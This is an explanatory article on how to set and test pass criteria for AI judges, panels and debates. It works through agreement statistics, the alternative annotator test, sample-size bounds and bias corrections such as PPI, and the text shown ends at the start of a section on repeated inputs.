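# Acceptance criteria for ensembles of AI judges and debating models

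## What judges, panels and debates are, and what a pass criterion contains

An AI judge is an AI model that grades the output of another AI model. Both are usually large language models (LLMs), programs that read and produce text. The judge is given grading instructions and a piece of work, such as an essay, a proof or code, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, to filter outputs before they reach customers, and to provide the reward signal for training new models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted an alternative to human ratings, which are the usual standard for open-ended answers but are slow and expensive to collect.

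An AI judge is useful only if its verdicts are right often enough for the job, so someone has to test it before relying on it. A pass criterion sets out, before anyone sees the test results, what the judge must achieve and in which settings a pass will count.

### Three ways to grade one answer

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that assigns several hundred jobs to eight machines so that every job meets its deadline, whenever such a schedule exists. The model returns ninety lines of code that work on a few small examples, but it is hard to tell from reading the code whether it works on every permitted input.

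The simplest set-up gives the problem and the code to a single judge, which answers "correct" or "incorrect". Zheng and colleagues call this single-answer grading. They distinguish it from pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two programs, and from reference-guided grading, in which it also sees a reference solution. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one output 5 and another 4 and still not reliably prefer the first when it sees the two side by side. Passing a test in one format therefore doesn't show that a judge would pass in the other.

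In a panel, several judges assess the same item and the tester combines their verdicts. Five judges might each read the scheduler without seeing the others' verdicts, and three votes would decide the outcome. The judges could be five different models or one model given five different instructions. How much the extra votes add depends on how often the judges make correlated errors, meaning errors about the same programs.

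In a debate, models argue for or against an answer, and a judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict. For example, a critic might claim that the scheduler drops a job whenever two deadlines coincide, and a second model would defend the code. Debate may help because checking one specific claim should be easier for the judge than finding the fault in ninety lines of code. To test whether opposition helps, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether verdicts improved simply because the judge had more text to read.

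In a group discussion, five models exchange arguments about the scheduler, revise their opinions and then vote. Many papers call this "multi-agent debate", which makes it easy to confuse with debate before a judge, but here the models that argue also decide. A debate before a judge can go wrong if the more persuasive side is wrong and the judge follows it, while a group discussion can go wrong if a confident member talks the others out of a correct verdict. The natural baseline for a debate is the same judge working alone or with a consultant. For a group discussion, it is the vote the same models would have cast before they talked. The survey by Li and colleagues puts models that collaborate and models that compete under one heading, multi-LLM systems, but evidence for debate before a judge is weak evidence about group discussion, and vice versa.

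### Ground truth, reliability and validity

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an item, known independently of the judges. For the scheduler, a correct verdict exists, and a proof of correctness or a very thorough test suite can come close to establishing it. Ten hand-written tests are not enough, because a wrong program may pass them all. For an essay or a piece of advice, researchers usually use human labels, which, as Li and colleagues note, people frequently treat as the ground truth. These labels contain mistakes too. "Gold labels" in a paper are the labels treated as true for the test, whatever their origin.

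Reliability is whether verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is whether they track what they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on judges and measurement theory, associates reliability with random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and validity with systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction.

A judge can be stable without responding to changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable and measures nothing. The equivalent judge answers "correct" to every program. Its verdict stays the same over a hundred runs, and when the variables are renamed or the functions reordered. It also stays the same when someone changes a "less than" to a "less than or equal to" and a scheduler starts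 missing deadlines by one minute.

Chen and colleagues measure this with two separate quantities: the share of harmless edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged and, among edits that change the correct verdict, the share that also change the judge's. They prove that neither quantity constrains the other. The stuck judge, which never reads its input, scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so a plain average gives it 0.5 and any threshold below 0.5 passes it. Giving more weight to stability on harmless edits makes this worse, since at 80 percent weight the stuck judge scores 0.8.

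A tester can measure a judge's reliability without knowing any right answers, but measuring validity requires something outside the judge to compare its verdicts against. Radiologists have the same problem when they assess image quality. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, observe that validity is often hard to assess because there is no reference standard, so studies compare raters with one another instead.

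### Measuring a judge against known answers

When ground truth is available and verdicts are yes or no, a two-by-two table called the confusion matrix shows how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs. For example, a test might contain 1,000 programs, of which 900 are correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | 855 (true positives, TP) | 45 (false negatives, FN) |
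| Program is wrong | 70 (false positives, FP) | 30 (true negatives, TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, TP / (TP + FN), here 855 / 900 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, TN / (TN + FP), here 30 / 100 = 0.30. So the judge waves through seven wrong programs in ten. (Some papers use "positive" for a detected fault, as medicine does for a detected disease, and then the two names change places.)

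Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (TP + TN) / total. Here it is 88.5 percent, lower than the 90 percent scored by a rule that accepts every program. Because so few programs in the set are wrong, a judge can miss most of the wrong ones and lose only a few points. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, point out more generally that always guessing the larger class earns an accuracy equal to that class's share of the data.

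Several measures try to correct for this. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the two raters are the judge and the ground truth. The judge accepts 92.5 percent of programs, and 90 percent of all programs are correct. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to correctness, the two would still agree on 0.925 × 0.90 + 0.075 × 0.10 = 84 percent of programs. Their observed agreement is 88.5 percent, so kappa is (0.885 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84), or about 0.28, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

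Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea but counts disagreement, and it also works with more than two raters, missing data and graded scores. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the formula as α = 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected from random coding. By a convention that goes back to Krippendorff, an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.80 allows tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. These cut-offs come from research in which people sort texts into categories, and researchers mostly apply them to agreement among raters. Five judges who all accept the same programs and reject the rest have an alpha of 1, even if they all miss the same bugs.

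The F1 score combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) with sensitivity, and simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Because the formula leaves out true negatives, the score depends on which class is called positive, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* explains. In the example, the judge's F1 is 0.94 if "correct" is the positive class and 0.34 if "wrong" is. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.64. The rule that accepts everything again beats the judge when "correct" is the positive class, with an F1 of 0.95, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

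The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth, for the case where both are yes or no:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC runs from −1 to 1, and for this judge it is again about 0.28. For the rule that accepts everything, the formula gives 0 / 0, but Chicco and Jurman show that filling the empty cells with a vanishingly small number gives a value of 0. They recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 because it is high only when a classifier does well on both classes.

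That is good advice for comparing two judges on the same items. It is less helpful for setting a threshold that will be reused on other sets of items, because all these summary figures change with the share of correct answers. The next table holds the judge's sensitivity at 0.95 and its specificity at 0.30, and varies only the share of programs that are correct.

| Share of programs that are correct | Accuracy of the judge | Accuracy of accepting everything | Kappa | MCC | Macro-F1 |
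|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 88.5% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 94.4% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

From the second row to the third, accuracy rises by six points and kappa falls by more than two thirds, even though the judge is no better or worse. Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappa values across studies because kappa is sensitive to prevalence in this way.

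Accuracy alone is therefore a poor pass criterion. A threshold of 88 percent would pass a judge that catches only three in ten wrong programs. It is safer to report sensitivity and specificity together, and readers can combine them with the share of judged answers that are correct to calculate accuracy and the other measures.

### The five parts of a pass criterion

A usable criterion specifies a measure, a reference, a threshold, a tolerated risk of error and a range of use. For example, the scheduling judge might have to show a specificity above 0.80 and a sensitivity above 0.90 on 1,000 programs that an exhaustive test suite has already labeled, 100 of them as wrong. The test may have at most a 5 percent chance of passing a judge that falls short on either measure. A pass would apply only to the current version of the judge and its instructions, and only when it judges Python solutions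 to scheduling problems written by the same model as the test programs.

The choice of measure should depend on the harm each kind of mistake does. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) uses a judge to grade automatic repairs of clashing code changes. It treats accepting a bad repair as the fatal error, since that would inflate every success rate computed afterwards, and tolerates a judge that is too strict. MCC would suit that use badly because it gives neither mistake extra weight. Specificity alone would not be enough either, because a judge can score 1.0 by rejecting everything.

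The reference is whatever the verdicts are compared with. It may be ground truth, the majority opinion of experts, or the level at which experts agree with each other. The alternative annotator test, for instance, checks whether a model can replace one member of a group of human annotators. A model that matches people may still be wrong, particularly on problems that people often get wrong.

A threshold is easy to change after seeing the results. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) limits how far a judge's score may lie from the human norm, and loosening that limit from 0.5 to 1.96 standard deviations raises the number of models in the top tier from 18 to 33. Neither limit is inherently correct, hence the advice in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) to set acceptable agreement in advance for the domain at hand, for example as a correlation above 0.7. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks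 Easier for Language Models* (2026) also fixes in advance which data may count, excluding any dataset whose split-half reliability, the consistency between two halves of the ratings, is below 0.5.

A pass criterion includes a tolerated risk because a test is only a sample, and a weak judge can pass by luck. Suppose a judge's true specificity is 0.80. Among 100 wrong programs it will reject 80 on average, but quite often 83 or 84. To keep its chance of passing under 5 percent, the tester has to require at least 87 rejections out of 100 (and, by the same calculation for sensitivity, at least 826 acceptances out of 900 correct programs). With only 20 wrong programs in the set, the judge would have to reject all 20. Good judges will sometimes fail such a strict test. One with a true specificity of 0.87 meets the 87-out-of-100 requirement only a little more than half the time. The test is limited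 by the number of wrong programs in it, and if one program in ten is wrong, finding 100 of them means labelling about 1,000 programs.

The last part of a pass criterion is the range of use, which defines where the pass applies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) says its results depend on two model families, two reference judges, four datasets, a few prompts and, for each experiment, one main way of generating text. Every judge test depends on conditions like these, whether or not they are written down. A pass may also stop applying if a provider updates the model behind the judge, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends a fresh validation after each update.

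### When labels are scarce or missing

The available labels determine how much of this a tester can do. If trustworthy labels exist for the actual items the judge will grade, the tester can fill in all five parts and use the calculation above. The labelled items should be drawn at random from the intended use, and the main obstacle is the cost of labelling enough wrong answers.

Often labels exist only for easier or related tasks. It may be impossible to tell whether the scheduler handles every case with eight machines and hundreds of jobs, but with two machines and six jobs a computer can try every possible schedule. A judge might reach a specificity of 0.90 on these small problems. It is questionable to assume the same figure for the large problem, because faults that survive in harder programs tend to be subtle. A tester can at least check whether specificity declines as the problems grow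 from two machines to three and four, which would be a reason not to use the judge on larger ones. If specificity holds steady, there is some support for doing so.

Judges are hardest to assess without labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) sorts common questions about a judge by the data needed to answer them. Measuring how often a judge's verdicts are right, and in which direction it errs, requires gold labels. Checking whether the verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions requires only several wordings. Testers can compute reliability coefficients from a single run without labels, but these describe the test items as much as the judge, and an error-free grader may get nearly the same value as a flawed one. Zhu therefore advises teams without labels to present these coefficients as facts about the items and the checklist.

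A judge can still fail a test that uses no labels. If its verdict on the scheduler code changes when someone renames a variable, one of the two verdicts is wrong, and the judge fails whichever it is. Passing a judge without labels requires a further assumption, such as that panel members make their mistakes independently, and the criterion is only as good as that assumption.

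## Tests against human labels

When no proof or exhaustive test suite can establish which answers are right, testers usually compare the judge with people. Several annotators label a sample of items, the judge grades the same sample, and the tester compares the results. The tester then needs a rule for how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers have no agreed answer to questions like "is an F1 score of 0.6 sufficient?", and they propose a test with a yes-or-no result.

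### The alternative annotator test

The test checks whether a judge fits in with a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. Suppose three programmers, A, B and C, read the same 100 scheduling programs and mark each one correct or incorrect. The tester sets A's labels aside and scores both A and the judge by how well they match B and C. If B and C both accept a program, a judge that accepts it scores 1, and if A rejects it, A scores 0. If B and C disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so A and the judge both score 0.5. (For ratings on a scale, the score is based on the distance from the other annotators' ratings, and for free text on a measure of similarity.)

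The judge's advantage probability is the share of items on which the judge scores at least as high as A, and A's is the share on which A scores at least as high as the judge. Ties count for both, so the two figures usually add up to more than 1.

Human labels cost more than a judge's, so the test gives the judge an allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled non-experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. For each item, let d be 1 if A scores strictly higher than the judge, −1 if the judge scores strictly higher, and 0 for a tie. The tester then runs a paired t-test:

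t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of d, and n is the number of items. The mean of d equals A's advantage probability minus the judge's, so a strongly negative t favors the judge.

The tester repeats this for B and C. Three tests give a weak judge three chances to win by luck, and the tests share data, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all declared wins at or below 5 percent. With three annotators, the tester sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The tester finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, and the judge wins that test and every test with a smaller p-value. The winning rate is the share of annotators the judge beats. The judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5, which means beating at least two of the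 three annotators.

The procedure needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. With fewer than 30 items, the t-test is unreliable, and the tester should use a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

The next table shows the calculation for three cases with 100 items. One calculation applies to all three annotators because they are assumed to be alike.

| Judge's advantage probability | Annotator's advantage probability | ε | t | p | Result |
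|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 | −3.4 | 0.0005 | Pass |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −1.7 | 0.047 | Fail |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.20 | −2.5 | 0.006 | Pass |

In the first row, the judge does better than the annotator on 20 programs and worse on 15, and they tie on 65. The mean of d is −0.05 and s is about 0.59, so t = (−0.05 − 0.15) / 0.059. In the second row, the judge does better on 15 and worse on 20, which gives a p-value of 0.047. That would be significant in a single test, but here the p-value has to be below 0.027, so the judge fails. The judge in the third row is exactly as good as in the second, but it passes because the tester has chosen a larger allowance.

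Medical statisticians use the same design, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one. A pass means that the judge trails a typical annotator by less than ε, if it trails at all. With more items, a judge can trail by more and still pass. With ε at 0.2 and the same share of ties, a judge that trails by about 8 points just passes on 100 items, and one that trails by about 16 points passes on 1,000.

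The allowance also grows with the cost of the annotators, so the test is most lenient when the labels come from experts. That seems a strange default for medical questions, say, where the harm from a wrong verdict can far outweigh the cost of an expert's time. Calderon and colleagues do suggest requiring a higher winning rate when the stakes are high.

### How judges did on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: two versions of Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the smaller open models Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B. These models are now several generations old, so the results are more informative about the test than about current judges. The tasks ranged from working out the star rating of a restaurant review to scoring photographs of skin lesions. The two open models were left out of two tasks because they can't process images.

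With plain instructions, 25 of the 56 model-dataset pairs passed. All six models passed on the star ratings, but none passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with chatbots, or on SummEval, where experts rate summaries. When the instructions also included four worked examples, two models passed on SummEval, and MT-Bench was the only dataset on which no model passed.

The results also differed within datasets. On the lesion photographs, every model passed on color features but struggled with shape features such as asymmetry. Another dataset covers ten aspects of the emotional support that chatbots give to queer teenagers. All the models did well on sensitivity, and all of them failed on four other aspects.

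Instructions mattered just as much. Calderon and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 items and three annotators from the emotional-support data. Adding four worked examples to the instructions raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's average winning rate from 0.02 to 0.61 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 0.03. A pass therefore applies only to the instructions used in the test.

A fail is harder to interpret, because it can mean a bad judge or too little data. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68 percent of items, while pairs of experts agreed 66 percent of the time, so GPT-4o doesn't seem much worse than the experts. But MT-Bench has only about two expert labels per item, so leaving one expert out leaves only one to compare with. Across the datasets, the best judge usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items when ε was 0.2, and needed roughly 100 to 150 when ε was 0.1. On three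 datasets it never passed at ε = 0.1, at any sample size.

### What a pass means

The test shows that a judge can stand in for a typical annotator, not that its labels are correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always gives the annotators' majority vote achieves an advantage probability of 1, which is the maximum, so even a judge that knows the true labels cannot score higher.

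This test can fail a judge for catching errors that the annotators missed. Suppose that 30 of the 100 programs miss some deadlines by one minute, and all three programmers overlook the bug. A judge that catches the bug loses to every programmer on those 30 programs. Even if it matches them on the other 70, the mean of d is 0.30, which is larger than any recommended allowance, and the judge fails. A judge that overlooks the same bug ties on all 100 programs and passes. So the test is only useful for tasks that the annotators can do. If they can't tell good answers from bad ones, a pass shows only that the judge makes the same mistakes.

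Lopsided labels cause a different problem, because a judge can pass without reading the programs. Suppose the three programmers agree on everything and reject 10 of the 100 programs, and the judge accepts all 100. It ties on 90 programs and loses on 10. With the allowance for experts, t = (0.10 − 0.20) / 0.030, or about −3.3, and the judge passes against all three. With ε at 0.15, it narrowly fails. Accuracy has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels.

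Something similar may have happened in the SummEval data. Mistral-7B's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, but its advantage probability was the highest of the six models, at 0.62. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and an advantage probability of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the imbalance of the labels. Ranking the judges by advantage probability would have put the worst one first, although the test itself didn't approve a bad judge, since no model passed on this dataset with plain instructions.

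The test also relies on the annotators being competent. Suppose the three programmers and the judge all choose their labels by tossing a coin. When A is left out, B and C split on half the programs, which produces automatic ties. On the other half, A and the judge win equally often. The mean of d is then around 0 and s is 0.5, so with ε at 0.15 and 100 items, t is about −3. The judge would usually pass, because it is no worse than the annotators. This is an exception to what Calderon and colleagues expect, which is that judges pass less often when annotators disagree a lot, because disagreement makes each comparison noisier.

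### Agreement cut-offs

One way to prevent this is to check first that the annotators agree with each other. It is sensible to use the customary cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.67 for Krippendorff's alpha to help decide whether a set of human labels is good enough to serve as a reference.

Many sets of human labels are unreliable. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) studied 631 German students' answers to questions in economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters had scored the answers on 103 criteria. Agreement between raters reached an alpha of 0.67 on only 5 of the 31 economics criteria and 32 of the 72 medical ones. When raters judged whether answers to one economics question contained a clear conclusion, alpha was 0.035, barely above chance.

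Alpha can be low even when raters almost always agree. For another economics question, the raters were unanimous on 93 percent of answers about whether the student had made a serious attempt, but alpha was only 0.15. Nearly every student had made one, and the few disagreements concerned the rare "no" ratings. A fixed cut-off of 0.80 would reject these labels, so the tester should look at the disagreements before throwing such labels away.

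A fixed agreement cut-off makes less sense as a pass criterion for the judge than a comparison with human agreement on the same items. Experts agree with each other 66 percent of the time on MT-Bench, so requiring a judge to agree with them 80 percent of the time would set a standard that the experts don't meet. On an easy task, 80 percent might be far too low. The comparison avoids both problems, although human errors still affect it.

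Baumartz and colleagues made such a comparison by replacing one rater with a model and recalculating alpha. If alpha stayed the same or rose, they counted the rater as replaceable. This test is easier to pass when the raters are worse, because a low alpha is easy to match. The result also depends on which rater is replaced. Replacing an eccentric rater raises alpha, but so does replacing the only rater who scored an answer correctly. When they replaced two raters instead of one, the number of criteria that passed in their main study rose from 89 to 93, and they observed that models tend to agree with one another more than people do.

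### Choosing the best of many judges

Researchers have begun to use the alternative annotator test as a routine check. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used AI judges to assess descriptions of what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks, and ε was 0.15. In the first task, the judge chose which of five descriptions best fitted a text. Its advantage probability was 0.89, against 0.81 for the students, and it beat two of the three. In the second task, the judge chose the better of two descriptions. Its advantage probability was 0.897, against 0.885 for the students, and it beat all three.

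Both judges passed, but the second result depends heavily on the allowance ε. On 50 items, a difference of 0.012 is well within sampling noise, so without ε there would be no evidence that the judge was any better than the students. The pass supports the modest claim that the judge picks descriptions much as these students would. Avrahamy and colleagues used other tests to check whether a description is true of the neuron, such as removing part of a neuron's weights and measuring what changed.

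The essay-scoring study had many more judges to choose from. Baumartz and colleagues tried 15 open models with various prompts, making 523 combinations in all, or roughly 50 for most of the eight exam questions. For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination could replace at least one rater without lowering alpha. At least one combination passed the alternative annotator test, with ε at 0.15, on 90 of the criteria.

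These numbers describe the best combination for each criterion, and Baumartz and colleagues call them best-case results. The average effect of replacing a rater was mostly negative, and only 14.6 percent of the replacements they tried left alpha unchanged or higher. The best combination varied by criterion, and the two methods often disagreed about which combinations were best. For most questions, their lists of the ten best combinations had only about two in common.

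Picking a winner from many candidates on the same data makes the winner look better than it is. If 50 useless judges each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Judges built from the same few models aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5 percent. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction doesn't fix this because it only accounts for the number of annotators.

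In the essay study, 42 percent of the combinations passed the alternative annotator test, which is too many for luck to explain all of them. But it's impossible to tell from the same data which of the combinations that passed would pass again. The usual remedy is to choose the judge on one set of items and test it on another. With an average of 79 answers per question, that would have left about 40 for the test, fewer than the recommended minimum. The alternative is to require stronger evidence from each candidate, for instance a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05 when there are 50 candidates.

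### How many items a threshold needs

The alternative annotator test compares a judge with people. A team that instead needs an absolute guarantee, for example that the judge accepts fewer than 5 percent of wrong programs, can treat the threshold as a confidence bound. This means asking how bad the judge could be and still produce the results the team saw.

The simplest case is a test in which the judge makes no errors. A judge with a true error rate of 5 percent has a 0.95^n chance of making no errors on n items, which falls just below 5 percent at 59 items. So if a judge makes no errors on 59 items, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the judge's error rate is below 5 percent. Supporting an error rate below 1 percent takes 299 items without an error, because 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. If the judge makes one error, the test needs 93 items to support a rate below 5 percent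 and 473 to support a rate below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, n items without an error support an error rate below about 3/n.

The team has to decide in advance how many errors it will allow. If it plans for 59 items, sees an error, and keeps adding items until the judge passes, the test no longer provides 95 percent confidence. Even a judge with a true error rate of 1 percent has only a 55 percent chance of judging 59 items without a mistake.

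These items must be independent draws from the intended use and of the right kind. To bound the share of wrong programs that a judge accepts, the team needs 59 or 299 *wrong* programs. If one program in ten is wrong, the team has to label about 590 or 2,990 programs to find that many. The 50 to 100 items of the alternative annotator test are enough to compare a judge with people, but not to show that its errors are rare.

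Mistakes in the human labels limit how low an error rate a test like this can show. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will seem to make errors on about 2 percent of items, and it has about a one in 400 chance of getting through 299 items without an apparent error. Labels with that error rate can't support a claim that a judge's error rate is 1 percent, however many labels there are, unless someone reexamines every disagreement.

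### Correcting a biased judge

A judge that fails these tests may still be useful for estimating averages. If a developer only wants to know what share of a model's programs is correct, individual mistakes don't matter as long as the developer can correct for their effect on the estimate.

The oldest correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A judge accepts some correct programs and some wrong ones:

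observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 accepts 80 percent of programs, the true share of correct programs is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73 percent. Out of 1,000 programs, about 727 are correct, and the judge accepts 691 of those. It also accepts 109 of the 273 wrong ones, for a total of 800 accepted.

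The correction is only as good as the two rates that go into it. If the specificity were really 0.50, the answer would be 67 percent, and if it were 0.70, the answer would be 77 percent. The smaller the denominator, the worse this gets. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, the denominator is 0.20, so any error in the observed rate grows fivefold. (Some methods estimate the two rates from several judges' votes alone, without human labels, but they need further assumptions about how the judges err.)

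Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average bias directly, without requiring its sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of 10,000 programs, and people also label a random 200 of them. Of those 200, the judge accepts 160 and the people accept 146, so the judge's acceptance rate is 7 percentage points too high. Subtracting 7 points from 80 percent gives an estimate of 73 percent for the whole set.

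A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ that determines how far to rely on the judge:

estimate = share correct among labelled items + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on unlabelled items − its acceptance rate on labelled items)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the labels.

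*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the precision of each method. The next table applies them to the example, with 200 random human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| How the developer uses the 200 labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone, without the judge | ±6.2 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±8.0 points |
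| PPI | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points |

The classic correction does worse here than ignoring the judge, because the developer has to estimate both rates from the same 200 labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this correction is always less precise than PPI when the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also show that no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples.

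A 90 percent confidence interval should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. In simulations with 2,000 items, judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 0.6 and 0.8, and as few as 20 human labels, all the corrected intervals contained it close to 90 percent of the time or more. Intervals that treated the judge's verdicts as correct often missed the true value. They did well only when about half the answers were correct, because the judge's two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, then cancelled out.

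The results on real data were similar. Chen, Lu and colleagues took votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models and choose a winner. They estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for a tenth of the comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the uncorrected intervals covered the true win rate 0 percent of the time for three of the six pairings of judge and opponent, and nearly 100 percent of the time for one. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts couldn't have known which case applied. The PPI++ intervals covered the true value about 90 percent of the time for every pairing. The classic correction's intervals always covered it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which is most of the possible range.

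Even the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, too wide to show which model users preferred when the true win rates were between 45 and 52 percent. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval of about 24 to 26 points, so judges this weak didn't save any human labels.

All these corrections assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the items the developer cares about. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.43 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1.14 when it was Qwen3-235B. Guessing would give a sum of 1. These figures are rough because there were so few labels, but they suggest that error rates measured on one model's answers may not carry over to another's. A developer who reuses last year's labels to correct verdicts on a new model may therefore apply the wrong correction.

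When labels are very scarce, a developer can also restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate how often a model fails. If people have found 20 failures and the judge flagged 16 of them, the method limits the judge's detection rate to a 75 percent credible interval, roughly 0.67 to 0.87. It limits the false alarm rate in the same way, then finds the failure rate that best explains all the data within those limits. A variant does this separately for the judge's more and less confident verdicts.

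The limits will sometimes exclude the true rates, which biases the estimate, but they also make it vary less from sample to sample. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to 9 percent lower than that of comparable methods, and up to 30 percent lower for the variant, with the largest gains when labels are few. The method is useful for tracking a model's progress but less suitable for a pass criterion, because a lower average error doesn't guarantee that the risk of passing a bad model stays below 5 percent.

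### How many labels a judge can save

For yes-or-no verdicts, with unlimited judge verdicts and the best correction, the number of human labels needed for a given margin of error falls by a fraction equal to the square of the judge's MCC. In the example above, the MCC is about 0.61 and its square is 0.375, so 200 labels plus the judge give the same margin of error as 320 labels alone. A judge with an MCC of 0.28, like the first scheduling judge, would save only 8 percent of the labels.

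*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller.

A judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades saves less than half of the human labels, because it makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90 of the 100 answers. The judge helps most if it catches all ten wrong answers and wrongly rejects ten correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, the square of the MCC is 0.44, and the developer saves 44 percent of the labels. The saving rises to 49 percent if the model and the judge are both right 99 percent of the time,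 and it approaches one half as they improve further.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a judge that is much more accurate than the model. A judge that is right 99 percent of the time, grading a model that is right 70 percent of the time, would cut the number of human labels to about a twentieth. Judges can be that much more accurate when they are given a reference solution or grade a much weaker model. They are unlikely to be when the model is the best one available and they are given only its answer.

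## Tests with repeated, altered and deliberately flawed inputs

Some tests of a judge need no human verdict on the original item. A tester who alters the item in a known way often knows how the alteration should affect the judge's verdict, even without knowing whether the first verdict was right. The next table lists five such tests.

| What the tester does | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|
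| Submits the same item again | Stay the same |
| Swaps the order of two answers | Favor the same answer as before |
| Changes the layout or paraphrases the text | Stay the same |
| Pads the answer with text that adds nothing | Stay the same or get worse |
| Plants an error | Get worse |

### Repeating the same question

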